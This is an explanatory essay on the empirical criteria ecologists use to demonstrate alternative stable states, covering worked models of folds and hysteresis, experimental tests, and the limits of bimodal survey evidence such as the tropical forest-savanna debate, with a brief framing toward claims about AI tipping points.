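# Empirical criteria for alternative stable states and what they say about AI tipping points

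## What an alternative stable state is

An ecosystem has alternative stable states if it can persist in two or more different conditions while everything that acts on it from outside stays the same. Ecologists have used the idea since the late 1960s to explain why some lakes, reefs and grasslands change abruptly and then do not change back. The standard example is a shallow lake, which at a moderate load of phosphorus and other nutrients can hold either clear water over a bed of submerged plants or murky green water with hardly any plants. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, cite gravel-pit lakes in one area of the UK that settled into one condition or the other, depending on how they were excavated, and stayed that way for decades.

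Both conditions maintain themselves. Submerged plants draw nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment down, and shelter *Daphnia*, small crustaceans that graze on algae, from fish. This clears the water, which lets light reach the plants. In a lake without plants, fish eat most of the *Daphnia*, so algae multiply. Fish also stir up mud as they root for food on the bottom. The algae and mud make the water too dark for plants to establish themselves.

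*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reduces this to three assumptions: turbidity (cloudiness) rises with the nutrient load, plants lower it, and plants disappear above some critical turbidity. At a low load, the water stays below the critical level even without plants, so plants come back and the lake always ends up clear. At a very high load, the water exceeds the critical level even with plants, so the lake always ends up murky. In between, the lake stays below the critical level only if it has plants, so either state can last, and which one an observer finds depends on the lake's past.

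### The vocabulary

The *state variable* is the quantity whose value shows which condition the system is in; in the lake, this could be the density of algae. The *driver* is an outside condition, such as the nutrient load, that affects the system but is not affected by it on the timescale of the study. Turbidity is a physical property of the water, but it is not a driver, because plants and algae change it. Scheffer and Carpenter describe it as a common misconception that every non-living condition is external.

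Whether something counts as a driver or a state variable can depend on the case. In the fishery example from Beisner (2003), fishing pressure is a driver if boats catch fish at a rate that doesn't depend on how many fish remain. If crews quickly respond to the size of the stock, fishing pressure becomes a second state variable, and the analyst has to model fish and fishers together.

A *stable state* is a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance. A system with two stable states at the same value of the driver is *bistable*, and a system with only one is *monostable*. A stable state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it, and the boundary between two basins is the *unstable threshold*. A system could in principle stay exactly on the threshold, but the slightest push would move it into one of the basins.

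Ecologists often picture a ball on a landscape with two valleys. The valleys are the basins and the ridge between them is the threshold. Beisner explains that the ball can change valleys if something pushes it over the ridge or if the landscape changes until the valley under the ball is gone. Experimenters make a matching distinction between a *pulse* perturbation, which pushes the state once and then stops, and a *press* perturbation, which changes the driver and holds it at the new value.

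A *fold* is the value of the driver at which a stable state meets the unstable threshold and its valley disappears. A bistable range normally has a fold at each end. This produces *hysteresis*, meaning that the forward and return shifts happen at different values of the driver even when the driver changes very slowly. The slow change matters because a slow-responding system with only one stable state will also lag behind a fast driver and trace what looks like the same loop. Beisner notes that hysteresis is common in systems with alternative stable states but not strictly necessary, because a system can sometimes return to a stable state along the path by which it left.

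### One equation, worked through

The smallest model with all of these features has one state variable, x, and one driver, d:

dx/dt = d + x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes. On the right, the term +x pushes x away from zero, more strongly the further away it is. The term −x³ pulls x back toward zero and is the stronger of the two once x is far enough from zero. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with a different letter for the driver, to model a single part of the climate that can tip.

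The system rests where the right side is zero, which means d = x³ − x. When d = 0, it rests at x = −1, 0 and 1. A resting point is stable if x returns to it after a small displacement. At x = 0.1 the rate of change is 0.1 − 0.001 = +0.099, so x moves up, away from zero. At x = −0.1 it moves down at the same rate. Zero is therefore the unstable threshold. At x = 0.9 the rate is +0.171 and at x = 1.1 it is −0.231, so x moves toward 1 from both sides and 1 is stable. By symmetry, −1 is also stable.

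The folds lie where the curve d = x³ − x turns around, which is where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. This happens at x = −0.577, where d = +0.385, and at x = +0.577, where d = −0.385 (exactly, d = ±√(4/27)). The system is bistable when d is between these two values and has one stable state when d is outside them.

| Driver d | Low state | Unstable threshold | High state | Distance from low state to threshold |
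|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 1.088 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.339 | 1.125 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | −0.523 | 1.153 | 0.11 |
| 0.385 (fold) | −0.577 | −0.577 | 1.155 | 0 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.160 | – |

Suppose the system starts in the low state at d = 0 and d rises very slowly. The state moves only from −1 to −0.786 by d = 0.3, and to −0.630 by d = 0.38. At d = 0.385 the low state and the threshold meet at x = −0.577 and disappear, so x climbs to the high state at 1.155. The last 0.005 of the rise in d moves x by almost 1.8, compared with 0.37 for the first 0.38.

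If d then falls just as slowly, the system sits at 1.125 when d = 0.3, although it sat at −0.786 at the same value on the way up. When d is back at its original value of 0, the system sits at 1 and has not returned to its original state. It stays on the high branch until d reaches −0.385, where the high state has fallen to 0.577 and meets the threshold. Then x drops to −1.155.

### Three routes to a shift

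*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts abrupt shifts by cause: a driver crosses a fold, random fluctuations carry the system out of its basin, or a driver changes faster than the system can follow. Real cases often combine these causes.

The slow rise of d above is the fold-crossing route, but even here the shift need not be immediate. At d = 0.4 the low state no longer exists, but the speed at x = −0.577 is only about 0.015, so the system stays near its old position for a while. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, point out that a system can avoid tipping if the driver overshoots the fold and comes back quickly enough.

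A random shock can tip the system without any change in the driver. At d = 0, a shock has to raise x by more than 1 to carry it from the low state over the threshold, but at d = 0.3 a rise of 0.45 is enough. The equation can also be pictured as a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2 − d·x, with the low state in a valley and the threshold on a ridge. The ridge stands 0.25 above the valley at d = 0 and only about 0.025 above it at d = 0.3. If the shocks are small and frequent, the average wait before a crossing grows exponentially with this height, so a tenfold drop can shorten the wait by far more than ten times. Over the same change in d, the low state moves by only about a fifth of a unit. Because the low state still exists after a shock tips the system, a shock in the other direction can bring the system back.

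Rate-induced tipping is less intuitive, and the cubic equation cannot produce it. If d jumps from any value in the bistable range to any other, the old low state is still on the low side of the new threshold, so x settles at the new low state. Ashwin and colleagues use a different equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which the driver λ shifts the whole landscape sideways without changing its shape. With μ = 1, every fixed λ has a stable state at x = −λ − 1 and a threshold two units above it at x = −λ + 1, and no value of λ is a fold. If λ rises at a steady rate r, the system's position relative to the moving landscape, y = x + λ, follows dy/dt = y² − 1 + r. When r is below 1, this equation has a stable resting point, at which x follows the moving stable state at a constant distance. When r is above 1, dy/dt is always positive, so the threshold overtakes x and x then increases without limit,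 even though a stable state exists at every moment.

Another example from Ashwin and colleagues tips in the same way, even though it has only one stable state, which attracts the system from every starting point. Such a system has to return to its stable state once the driver stops changing. A sudden, large shift under a fast-changing driver is therefore not enough to show that a system has alternative stable states, and the driver has been changing fast in most of the AI cases people want to make claims about.

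### Feedback is necessary but not sufficient

A positive feedback is a loop in which a change in the state causes more change in the same direction. A closed chain of effects forms a positive loop if the product of their signs is positive. The individual effects can be negative. For example, two species that suppress each other form a positive loop, because an increase in the first reduces the second, which lets the first increase further.

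*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) explains why two stable states require such a loop. Thomas conjectured, and Soulé proved in 2003, that a system of ordinary differential equations with two or more resting points (apart from certain borderline cases) must contain a positive loop. In the cubic equation, the loop is the term +x. Without that term, the equation becomes dx/dt = d − x³, which has exactly one resting point for every value of d. A model without positive feedback therefore cannot have alternative stable states of this kind.

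The reverse inference fails, and Paige and colleagues show it with two competing species, N₁ and N₂. Each grows towards a limit, each suffers from the other with strength c, and a small trickle of migrants, 0.1 per unit of time, keeps both from dying out:

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − cN₂) + 0.1

and the same for N₂ with the roles exchanged. With strong competition, c = 2, there are two stable states. One species holds a density of 0.887 and the other 0.113, and the starting numbers decide which is which. With weak competition, c = 0.5, both species end at 0.755 from any start. The loop is there in both versions, with the same signs, and only its strength differs.

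The lake works the same way. Scheffer and colleagues offer a minimal model in which x stands for the nutrients held in algae:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x)

Here a is the nutrient load, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r is the strength of internal recycling, which switches on as x passes a level h. The switch is f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ), and a larger p makes it more abrupt. Two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, grows faster with x than the losses do, meaning the maximum slope of r·f(x) exceeds b. With r and h both set to 1, a gentle switch (p = 2) has a maximum slope of 0.65, and an abrupt one (p = 8) has a maximum slope of 2.03. A lake with a loss rate of 1 could therefore be bistable only with the abrupt switch, although an arrow diagram would look identical for both. According to Scheffer and colleagues, deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients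 where shallow ones show strong hysteresis. A self-reinforcing feedback is therefore a precondition for a tipping point, but anyone who argues for a tipping point must also show that the feedback is strong enough.

### Where the idea came from, and why the diagnosis matters

In 1947 the botanist A. S. Watt described plant communities that took different forms in similar surroundings. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the idea a mathematical form in 1969. Beisner quotes his central distinction between communities governed by linear equations and those governed by nonlinear ones. Linear equations allow only one stable mixture that contains all the species, though there may be others with some species missing, while nonlinear equations allow several that contain them all.

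Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, applied the idea to field records. He separated stability, meaning how quickly a system returns to equilibrium, from resilience, meaning how much disturbance it can absorb before its relationships change. His best-known cases are fish stocks in the North American Great Lakes. Before 1930, crews fished sturgeon, herring and whitefish heavily until the catches collapsed, and the stocks did not recover when the fishing eased. Sturgeon grow and mature slowly, so their failure to recover is not surprising. The herring's decline is harder to blame on poor water quality, because it came in the early 1920s, before the worst deterioration of the water. Holling also cited a 17-year grazing experiment in the western United States, in which removing the cattle did not bring back the grass once shrubs and trees had taken most of the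 soil moisture. He conceded that his sample was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. In 1977 Robert May extended the theory to grazing, harvesting, insect pests and parasites of humans. A long dispute followed over what would count as proof.

The dispute affects how polluted lakes should be managed. Holling noted that lakes gradually returned to less extreme conditions after towns diverted their sewage, though recovery was slow because the sediments had stored nutrients. In such cases, removing the cause is enough, given time. Under hysteresis, returning the nutrient load to its level just before the collapse leaves the lake murky for as long as the load stays there. Managers then have to cut the load much further or change the lake's state directly. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing much of the fish stock can make a lake clear again in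 a lasting way, provided the nutrient level is not too high.

People now make claims of this form about AI. Some are about the systems themselves: that generative models trained on the output of earlier models degrade beyond recovery, that the path a training run takes determines where it ends up, or that groups of AI agents flip from one shared convention to another. Others are about the people who use them: that skills lost to automation do not come back, that bans and outages reveal that people depend on AI, and that civilization could pass a point of no return.

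## The same-environment and persistence criteria

The dispute over how to prove that alternative stable states exist began with a study the marine ecologist J. P. Sutherland published in 1974. He studied fouling communities, the animals and algae that coat docks and ship hulls, on settling plates, which are panels where drifting larvae can attach. He argued that adults already on a plate could keep later larvae off it, so what grew there depended on which larvae were around when space was free. He concluded that "multiple stable points are an undeniable reality", although Paige and colleagues note that he could not replicate his results.

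Knowlton (2004), in *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems*, recounts that Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa reviewed the published examples of alternative stable states in 1983 and accepted none of them. Some studies compared places with different physical conditions, and some had not run long enough to show that the communities were stable. In others, the difference lasted only while people kept up the disturbance that had caused it. One example is an urchin barren (seabed that sea urchins have stripped of kelp) that persists only because people hunt the otters that eat the urchins.

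This critique led to two standards. Both states must occur in the same environment, without continued human intervention to maintain either one, and each must outlast the individuals that founded it. The communities on Sutherland's plates do not meet the persistence standard, because nothing maintained them once their first settlers had died.

### One full turnover

Survivors of a disturbance can occupy a site for as long as they live, even if their offspring could never replace them there. Connell and Sousa therefore wanted a state to last until new individuals had replaced all the original ones. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, expressed this as a ratio: the time experimenters watched the system after they stopped disturbing it, divided by the life span of the longest-lived species involved. A ratio of 1 or more counts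 as a complete turnover. The state may fluctuate during that time, provided the pattern of fluctuation stays the same.

Even experiments that look long can fail this standard. When Robert Paine removed starfish from a rocky shore, mussels grew too large for starfish to eat, and the dense bed was still there after 15 years. But mussels of this species can live for about 20 years. The bed consisted of ageing survivors and was shrinking at its edges. With starfish back on the shore, no young mussels would grow large enough to escape them and replace the survivors.

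A dry rangeland shows even more clearly the danger of ending observations too early. Shrubs still dominated 20 years after the cattle had gone, but an area without cattle for 39 years had returned to grass. Holling's example of a range where grass failed to return rested on 17 years of observation, which now looks too short. Schröder and colleagues estimated the shrubs' life span at about four decades, but they did so after the fact, so the case is weaker evidence that observing for one turnover is enough.

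One turnover can be far too short. *Community assembly*, a simulation study that also discusses laboratory evidence, describes microbial communities that differed for 20 to 40 generations because their species had arrived in different orders, but then converged on a single state. These communities would have met the turnover criterion long before they converged, so one turnover is only a minimum, and slow convergence counts against a claim of alternative stable states however many turnovers have passed. If a strongly disturbed system recovers in less than one turnover, researchers don't need to observe it for the full turnover.

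### When organisms make their own environment

In 1984 C. H. Peterson objected that a strict demand for identical environments could rule out alternative stable states in advance, because organisms change the places they live in. Ghost shrimp prefer coarse sediment, for example, and their burrowing makes sediment coarser. An ecologist who found shrimp in coarse sediment and clams in finer sediment nearby would record two environments, even if the shrimp had created the difference. *Methods and metaphors in community ecology* supports Peterson with a rule of thumb that ecologists should be suspicious of any definition that lets an important empirical question be answered without observation.

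Sousa and Connell replied in 1985. According to Knowlton, ecologists have since accepted that different physical conditions do not disprove alternative stable states if the organisms caused the difference. Schröder and colleagues cite the exchange and add that, where organisms modify their habitat, experimenters must also test the feedback to find out whether the community caused the physical difference or resulted from it.

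Peterson set a stricter requirement, that experimenters show both communities on "the very same site". Petraitis, Methratta and colleagues (2009) explain why in *Experimental confirmation of multiple community states in a marine ecosystem*. A shore that looks uniform may contain unmeasured differences, which could explain a patchwork of communities without a second stable state.

Trees that enrich their own soil are a hard case. Let x stand for tree cover and s for soil fertility, both measured from a midpoint so that they can be negative. Tree cover follows the cubic equation of the previous section, with soil fertility in the place of the driver, and the soil in turn responds to the trees:

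dx/dt = s + x − x³

ds/dt = ε(0.5x − s)

The number ε sets how quickly the soil responds. The system rests where s = 0.5x and x³ = 1.5x, which gives a wooded state at x = 1.22 and s = 0.61, a grassy state at x = −1.22 and s = −0.61, and an unstable point at zero. Someone who measured the two soils would find them very different, and if they treated soil as a fixed driver, they would conclude that each soil can support only one community, because 0.61 lies beyond the fold at 0.385. Yet both states exist under the same rainfall and on the same bedrock, and only the starting point determines which one the system reaches. A strict reading of the same-environment criterion would miss the second state because it counts the soil as part of the environment, when it is part of the system's state.

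Suppose an experimenter cuts down enough trees to lower x from 1.22 to −1.22 but leaves the soil alone. With ε = 10, the soil becomes infertile almost immediately and the site stays grassy. With ε = 0.01, the soil is still fertile when seedlings come up, so the forest grows back. This recovery does not show that the forest is the only stable state, because the experimenter changed only one of the two state variables.

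Schröder and colleagues allow an exception for very slow factors, which experimenters can treat as constant even if the system affects them. For example, if trees take a thousand years to build a soil, a ten-year study of seedlings can treat that soil as a driver. But in a study of whether forest can persist indefinitely, the soil is part of the state. One generation of trees is then too short a test, because those trees may depend on fertility that was already in the soil.

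Even a laboratory does not guarantee identical conditions. *Multistability and Reversibility of Aerobic Granular Sludge Microbial Communities* describes wastewater reactors in which bacterial communities moved among several lasting states. The experimenters suspected triggers such as high pH and a lack of trace elements, and could not be certain that conditions were the same before and after each shift. The environment can vary, however, as long as each culture experiences the same regime. In *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, four starting mixtures of three bacterial species led to two different end states. Each mixture reached the same end state whether the experimenters diluted the cultures by a constant factor or alternated between weak and strong dilution.

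### Pushing the state or changing the driver

Ecologists also disagreed because they used two definitions. Community ecologists held the environment fixed and looked for several lasting combinations of species, while ecosystem ecologists changed the environment and looked for abrupt shifts. Beisner and colleagues attributed the difference to which quantities each group treated as state variables and which as drivers, as in the fishery example. Once the definitions are reconciled, both groups must show two states that are each stable at the same value of the driver.

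A pulse experiment can meet this standard directly. In the cubic equation at d = 0, a push of 1.1 from the low state moves the system to the high state, where it stays. This establishes that a second stable state exists but doesn't show where the folds are, so a manager would not know how far the driver could safely move. A return to the original state is harder to interpret because it can happen whether or not a second stable state exists. At d = 0, the system returns after a push of 0.9 even though the second state exists. At d = 0.5, it has only one stable state and returns to it after a push of any size.

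A press experiment is easier to misread. Suppose an experimenter raises d from 0 to 0.5 and holds it there. The cubic system moves from −1 to 1.19 and stays. A system with only one stable state, dx/dt = d − x³, moves from 0 to 0.79 and also stays. Ecologists call the second kind of change a phase shift, in which the only stable state moves because the environment has changed. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to bring d back to 0. The cubic system then settles at 1 instead of returning to −1, while the other system goes back toward 0.

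This reversal sometimes happens naturally. *Consequences of kelp forest ecosystem shifts and predictors of persistence* reports that a kelp forest gave way to urchin barrens during a marine heatwave and did not recover once conditions had largely returned to those before 2014. The paper's interpretation is that the forest shifted to an alternative stable state. But the coast had also lost the sunflower star, an important predator. If something outside the system, such as disease, still keeps the stars away, one driver has not returned to its old value and the change to barrens could be a phase shift.

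### Four conclusive tests

Schröder and colleagues accept four kinds of experiment as conclusive tests.

In the test for discontinuity, experimenters raise the driver and then lower it, slowly enough for the system to settle at every step. A system with two stable states should show hysteresis. The main risk is moving the driver too fast, which can produce a false hysteresis loop in a system with only one stable state. Experimenters also have to move the driver past the fold, because exactly at the fold the system's rate of change is zero and it stays where it is. A set of tanks, each held at its own nutrient level, cannot show discontinuity because the level in each tank is never raised and then lowered. The test takes so long that the reviewers found only one conclusive case, in baker's yeast.

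Evidence for alternative stable states does not always require a full hysteresis loop. It is enough that the system shifts at one value of the driver and fails to shift back when the driver passes that value again. *Alternate Stable States Theory* (Guarini and Coston-Guarini, 2024) describes a model in which two strong competitors live at one site and each receives a few immigrants. Once the influx of the rarer species exceeds 0.04 per unit of time, that species takes over. Reducing its influx again never reverses the takeover, because both states are possible everywhere below 0.04.

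The test for non-recovery is a pulse experiment followed for at least one turnover. If the system has two stable states and the push is large enough, it stays in its new state. Most inconclusive tests of this kind ended too early. The size of the disturbed area can also matter, since a small clearing may fill in from its edges while a large one does not. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* recently reported that a community of human gut bacteria remained altered after a temporary disturbance because subpopulations of the same species switched between different modes of behaviour. An experimenter who only counted species could have missed this switching.

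To test for divergence, experimenters set up several copies of a system under the same conditions but with different starting mixtures. If the system has two stable states, the copies should end up in different ones. They can converge anyway if they all start in the same basin, so convergence is weak evidence against alternative stable states unless the starting points were far apart. If the copies differ in the order in which species arrive, a false positive is the greater risk. A community may look stable only because a species that could invade it never got the chance, so every species must have at least one opportunity to enter. A safer test is to assemble each apparently stable community and expose it to every missing species in turn, but the number of trials soon becomes unmanageable.

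To test for random divergence, experimenters treat replicates identically and let chance push them apart. With two stable states, the replicates should fall into a few recurring patterns, each lasting through a turnover. Chaotic dynamics can also separate identical replicates, but each should then follow its own course. With too much noise, replicates cross between basins too often for experimenters to tell the basins apart. Experimenters also learn little about the mechanism from a positive result.

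Every test except the one for discontinuity can miss a second state if the experimenters pick the wrong value of the driver. In Jonathan Chase's experiment with pond animals, the starting densities of predators and prey decided the outcome only at intermediate productivity. Guarini and Coston-Guarini therefore want experimenters to start with a mathematical model that predicts where the basins lie, and they doubt that anyone can establish alternative stable states in systems with many variables. A model helps in choosing the starting points, but if replicates in the same environment remain different through many turnovers, the result is valid without one.

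### Evidence that falls short

Schröder and colleagues reviewed 35 experiments and rejected 14, mostly because the experiments were too short. Short experiments can show only that history affects a system for a while. If the effect fades, there is no threshold to avoid, and recovery does not require a large reversal of the driver.

They also left out experiments that demonstrated only a positive feedback. On tidal flats, for example, diatoms (single-celled algae) secrete substances that bind the sediment, which slows erosion and helps the diatoms persist. Ecologists have used experiments on this feedback to argue for alternative stable states, but the experiments tested only one interaction, and negative feedbacks elsewhere in the system may outweigh it. The same problem arises with the Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly when it is sparse, perhaps because mates are hard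 to find. If scarcity lowers the birth rate but also improves survival, the population as a whole may have no threshold, so the effect has to appear in total population growth.

### A checklist

Researchers need a rule for telling states apart before they can say that a system has changed state. Petraitis and colleagues based their rule on 52 natural sites, made up of mussel beds and stands of seaweed, and then used it to classify their experimental plots. Basing the rule on independent data prevents experimenters from choosing a dividing line because it splits their own results into two groups. The table applies this and the other criteria to the rangeland that lost its cattle.

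| Question | What the answer should include | The former cattle range |
|---|---|---|
| What is the state? | A measurable quantity, and an independent rule for telling two states apart | Cover of grass and shrubs |
| What is the driver? | An outside condition with the same value or regime for both states; the system itself must have caused any other difference | Grazing by cattle, which ended and did not resume |
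| What is the turnover time? | The life span of the longest-lived part of the state, and the number of turnovers observed | About four decades, estimated afterwards; half a turnover at 20 years and one at 39 |
| Which of the four tests was run? | The size of the push or the range of the driver, and the outcome | Non-recovery after grazing: shrubs remained at 20 years, but grass had returned by 39 |

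## What two-peaked distributions and steep responses can show

All four conclusive tests require experimenters to manipulate a system or set up copies of it. They cannot do this with the Amazon rainforest, and doing it in hundreds of lakes would take decades. Ecologists therefore often rely on surveys, in which they measure the state variable at many sites and plot a histogram of how many sites have each value.

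If the sites have two stable states, most of them should lie near one or the other, and few should lie near the unstable threshold between them. The histogram should therefore be *bimodal*, with two peaks separated by a trough. Paige and colleagues describe the method as a space-for-time substitution, in which differences between sites at one moment stand in for the changes a single site would go through over a very long time.

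The inference assumes that the sites have comparable environments, that each has had time to approach a stable state, and that the survey includes sites from both basins. Van Nes and colleagues warn in *Tipping points in tropical tree cover* (2014) that the direction of past changes in conditions can bias a survey. If a region has been drying for centuries, for example, most sites in the bistable range may still be forest, and the survey could miss the second state.

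A histogram with one peak is weak evidence against alternative stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that tests for multiple peaks often miss them in datasets as small as those ecologists usually have. Two peaks don't establish alternative stable states either, because the driver's own distribution may have two peaks, or the system may respond steeply to the driver while having only one stable state. A small change to the cubic equation from the first section shows how a steep response can produce two peaks.

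### Two peaks from one stable state

Let r stand for the strength of the feedback:

dx/dt = d + r·x − x³

With r = 1, this is the original equation. With r = −0.05, the positive feedback is gone, and the middle term pulls x weakly toward zero. The system is at equilibrium where d = x³ + 0.05x. The right side always increases with x, so each value of d has exactly one stable state.

Suppose that d differs between sites and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that every site has reached its stable state. The sites in a narrow band of x are the same sites as those in the matching band of d, and the band of d is 3x² + 0.05 times as wide. The density of x is therefore

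p(x) = q(x³ + 0.05x) · (3x² + 0.05)

where q is the normal density of d. At x = 0 the second factor is 0.05, and at x = 0.4 it is 0.53, which is 10.6 times as large. The first factor works in the other direction, because a site at x = 0.4 needs d = 0.084, and this value is only 0.70 times as common as d = 0. Multiplying 10.6 by 0.70 gives about 7.4, so sites are about seven times as dense around 0.4 as around zero. By symmetry the same holds at −0.4, and the two peaks lie almost exactly at these values. Only about 5% of sites fall between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 27% between 0.3 and 0.5.

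The most common environment, d = 0, thus produces the rarest state. Near d = 0, a small change in d changes x by about 20 times as much, so few sites have a d that puts x in the middle. The trough marks the steepest part of the response, where there is no threshold.

When r is positive, the system does have folds. The same calculation as in the first section puts them at x = ±√(r/3), which corresponds to

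d = ±2(r/3)^(3/2)

The bistable range is ±0.385 when the feedback strength r is 1 and ±0.012 when r is 0.1, so a tenfold drop in r makes the range about 32 times narrower.

| Feedback r | Folds | Share of sites between the folds | State at d = 0 after a slow rise from −0.5 | State at d = 0 after a slow fall from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | ±0.012 | 10% | −0.32 | 0.32 |
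| 1 | ±0.385 | over 99% | −1 | 1 |

The first two rows would be very hard to tell apart in field data. With r = 0.1, no site can rest between −0.18 and 0.18, while with r = −0.05 about 12% of sites do. In a survey of 50 sites, that is none versus about six, and measurement errors or recent disturbances could easily put a few sites in the gap. Plotting x against d would not help much either, because an error of 0.02 in d is nearly as large as the whole bistable range of 0.024.

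For a manager, these two systems are also similar. With r = 0.1, reversing a shift requires moving the driver only 0.024 further back than the point where the shift happened, compared with 0.77 when r = 1. The width of the loop therefore matters more in practice than whether there is a loop, and two peaks in a histogram don't show how wide the loop is.

### Peaks caused by noise

So far, every site has been exactly at a stable state. Random shocks alone can create two peaks if their strength depends on the state. For example, the system dx/dt = −x has only one stable state, at zero. Suppose we add random shocks with variance s(1 − x²) per unit of time, which are strongest at zero and vanish at x = ±1. The long-run density of x is then proportional to (1 − x²) raised to the power (1/s) − 1.

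With weak shocks (s = 0.5), the power is 1 and the density has a single peak at zero. With strong shocks (s = 2), the power is −0.5, so the density is lowest at zero and rises toward both ends, reaching 2.3 times its value at zero by x = 0.9. Shocks are stronger in the middle, where they push the system away from zero, and weaker near the ends, where it stays longer. As a result, the system spends the least time around its only stable state.

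Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, found another way for noise to produce two peaks. They simulated two competing species under 2,500 combinations of competition and noise, with 50 runs of each. When competition was weak, the model had one stable state, in which both species persisted. But noise sometimes pushed one species close to extinction, and a species with few individuals recovers slowly. The system stayed there long enough to form a second peak, even though the nearby equilibrium was unstable.

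In Abbott and Dakos's main model, the shocks had the same strength at every population size. Two peaks typically appeared when the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.2 to 0.4, whether the system had one stable state or two. In a second version, the shocks were proportional to population size, and two peaks appeared at a noise level of around 0.3 with one stable state and around 0.45 with two. Abbott and Dakos had hoped that ecologists could use the noise level to tell which kind of system they were looking at. They concluded that this probably would not work, because the differences were small and an ecologist in the field would have nothing to compare them with.

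### Forest and savanna

Tropical savanna is grassland with scattered trees, and some of it grows where there is enough rain for closed forest. Fire may explain this. Grass burns easily and fires kill young trees, which keeps the savanna open, while dense trees suppress the grass and keep fires out. In 2011, two teams used satellite data to look for the two peaks that this feedback could produce.

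Hirota, Holmgren and colleagues (2011), in *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, used tree cover estimates from the MODIS satellite instrument for 1 km squares in Africa, Australia and South America. The distribution of tree cover had three peaks: treeless land, savanna at around 20% and forest at around 80%. Few squares had tree cover near 5% or 60%. Wetter regions had more forest, but the savanna and forest peaks stayed at nearly the same tree cover. The researchers inferred two hysteresis loops and a threshold near 60%, below which a forest could turn into savanna by itself.

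A steep response to rainfall alone could not produce this pattern, because sites with the same rainfall would then have the same tree cover. If there is only one stable state, some other condition must differ between those sites. Hirota and colleagues acknowledged that their sites differed in soil, topography, variability of rainfall and human pressure, and that these differences widened the range of rainfall over which each state appeared.

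Staver, Archibald and Levin (2011), in *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest*, checked some of these conditions. In Africa and South America, they found two peaks in tree cover where annual rainfall was between 1,000 and 2,500 millimetres and the dry season lasted less than seven months. Within this range, fire separated forest from savanna, while soil texture did not. Australia had no second peak because regions with enough rain had dry seasons too long for forest. Staver and colleagues found no separate treeless peak. Wuyts and colleagues (2019), in *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment*, say this is most likely because the 2011 study left out areas with bare soil.

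The feedback between fire and tree cover predicts the link between them, but the link is not enough to establish that there are alternative stable states. Fire hardly spreads once tree cover exceeds 45 to 50%, so the trees partly control it and it does not count as an external driver. The same link would also appear without a second stable state if people lit fires in some places and not in others.

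Rainfall is not a perfect driver either, because trees increase rainfall in some parts of the world. Hirota and colleagues noted that vegetation and climate together might have alternative stable states even where vegetation alone does not. A survey that sorts sites by their current rainfall would not reveal such states, just as the soil measurements in the previous section's example hid a second state.

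#### Did the satellite product create the trough?

MODIS measures reflected light, and a regression tree converts the measurements into tree cover. A regression tree is a statistical model that sorts pixels into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. In 2014, Hanan and colleagues used simulated data and a model with nine groups to argue that this method can produce gaps in the tree-cover distribution that do not exist on the ground.

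Staver and Hansen (2015), in *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, replied that Hanan and colleagues had not examined the errors in the real product. The real model also had 109 groups, which gives a much smoother range of values. Staver and Hansen examined the errors and found that calibration bias did not explain the gap between low and high tree cover. They conceded that the product was too imprecise below about 20 to 30% cover to count peaks there. This leaves the case for a separate treeless state much weaker than the case for separate forest and savanna states.

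*MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover* (Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues, 2017) then reported a problem in the data used to train the model. The model's developers had sorted pixels 30 metres across into four classes, recording tree cover of 0 to 10% as 0%, 11 to 40% as 25%, 41 to 60% as 50%, and 61 to 100% as 80%. Then they averaged these values over larger squares. A square in which every pixel has 58% cover is therefore recorded as 50%, and one in which every pixel has 63% is recorded as 80%. Even along a smooth gradient from open land to forest, the recorded values bunch together at 0, 25, 50 and 80%.

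In simulations, Gerard and colleagues found that the procedure could create false troughs at 8 to 18%, 33 to 45% and 55 to 75% tree cover. The last range includes the 60% threshold that Hirota and colleagues inferred. The evidence from real landscapes is less complete. In Zambia, maps trained without the classes reproduced a continuous range of tree cover, while the standard product had too few values near 10% and 40%. For the trough near 60%, Gerard and colleagues had only an inconclusive comparison from four sites in the Americas.

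Ecologists still disagree about how much this matters. In *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system*, Flores and colleagues (2024) considered the product unsuitable for separating grassland from savanna but fairly robust for separating savanna from forest. *A Changing Number of Alternative States in the Boreal Biome* (2015) reports that a newer version of the product changed the number of peaks in northern vegetation, which is less reassuring.

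Independent measurements can avoid the problem. Dantas and colleagues (2016) presented field measurements of the total cross-section of tree trunks in tropical America and Africa as evidence for alternative states. But tree cover maps from other satellites show much scatter and no obvious gap.

#### Did the environment create the peaks?

Even if the peaks are real, environmental differences might explain them. Bathiany, Kim and Boers (2025), in *Multiple modes in tropical tree cover*, showed that this is mathematically possible. They modeled tree cover as the product of two S-shaped functions, each depending on one normally distributed environmental condition. The distribution of tree cover had three peaks, even though each pair of values for the two conditions had exactly one stable state.

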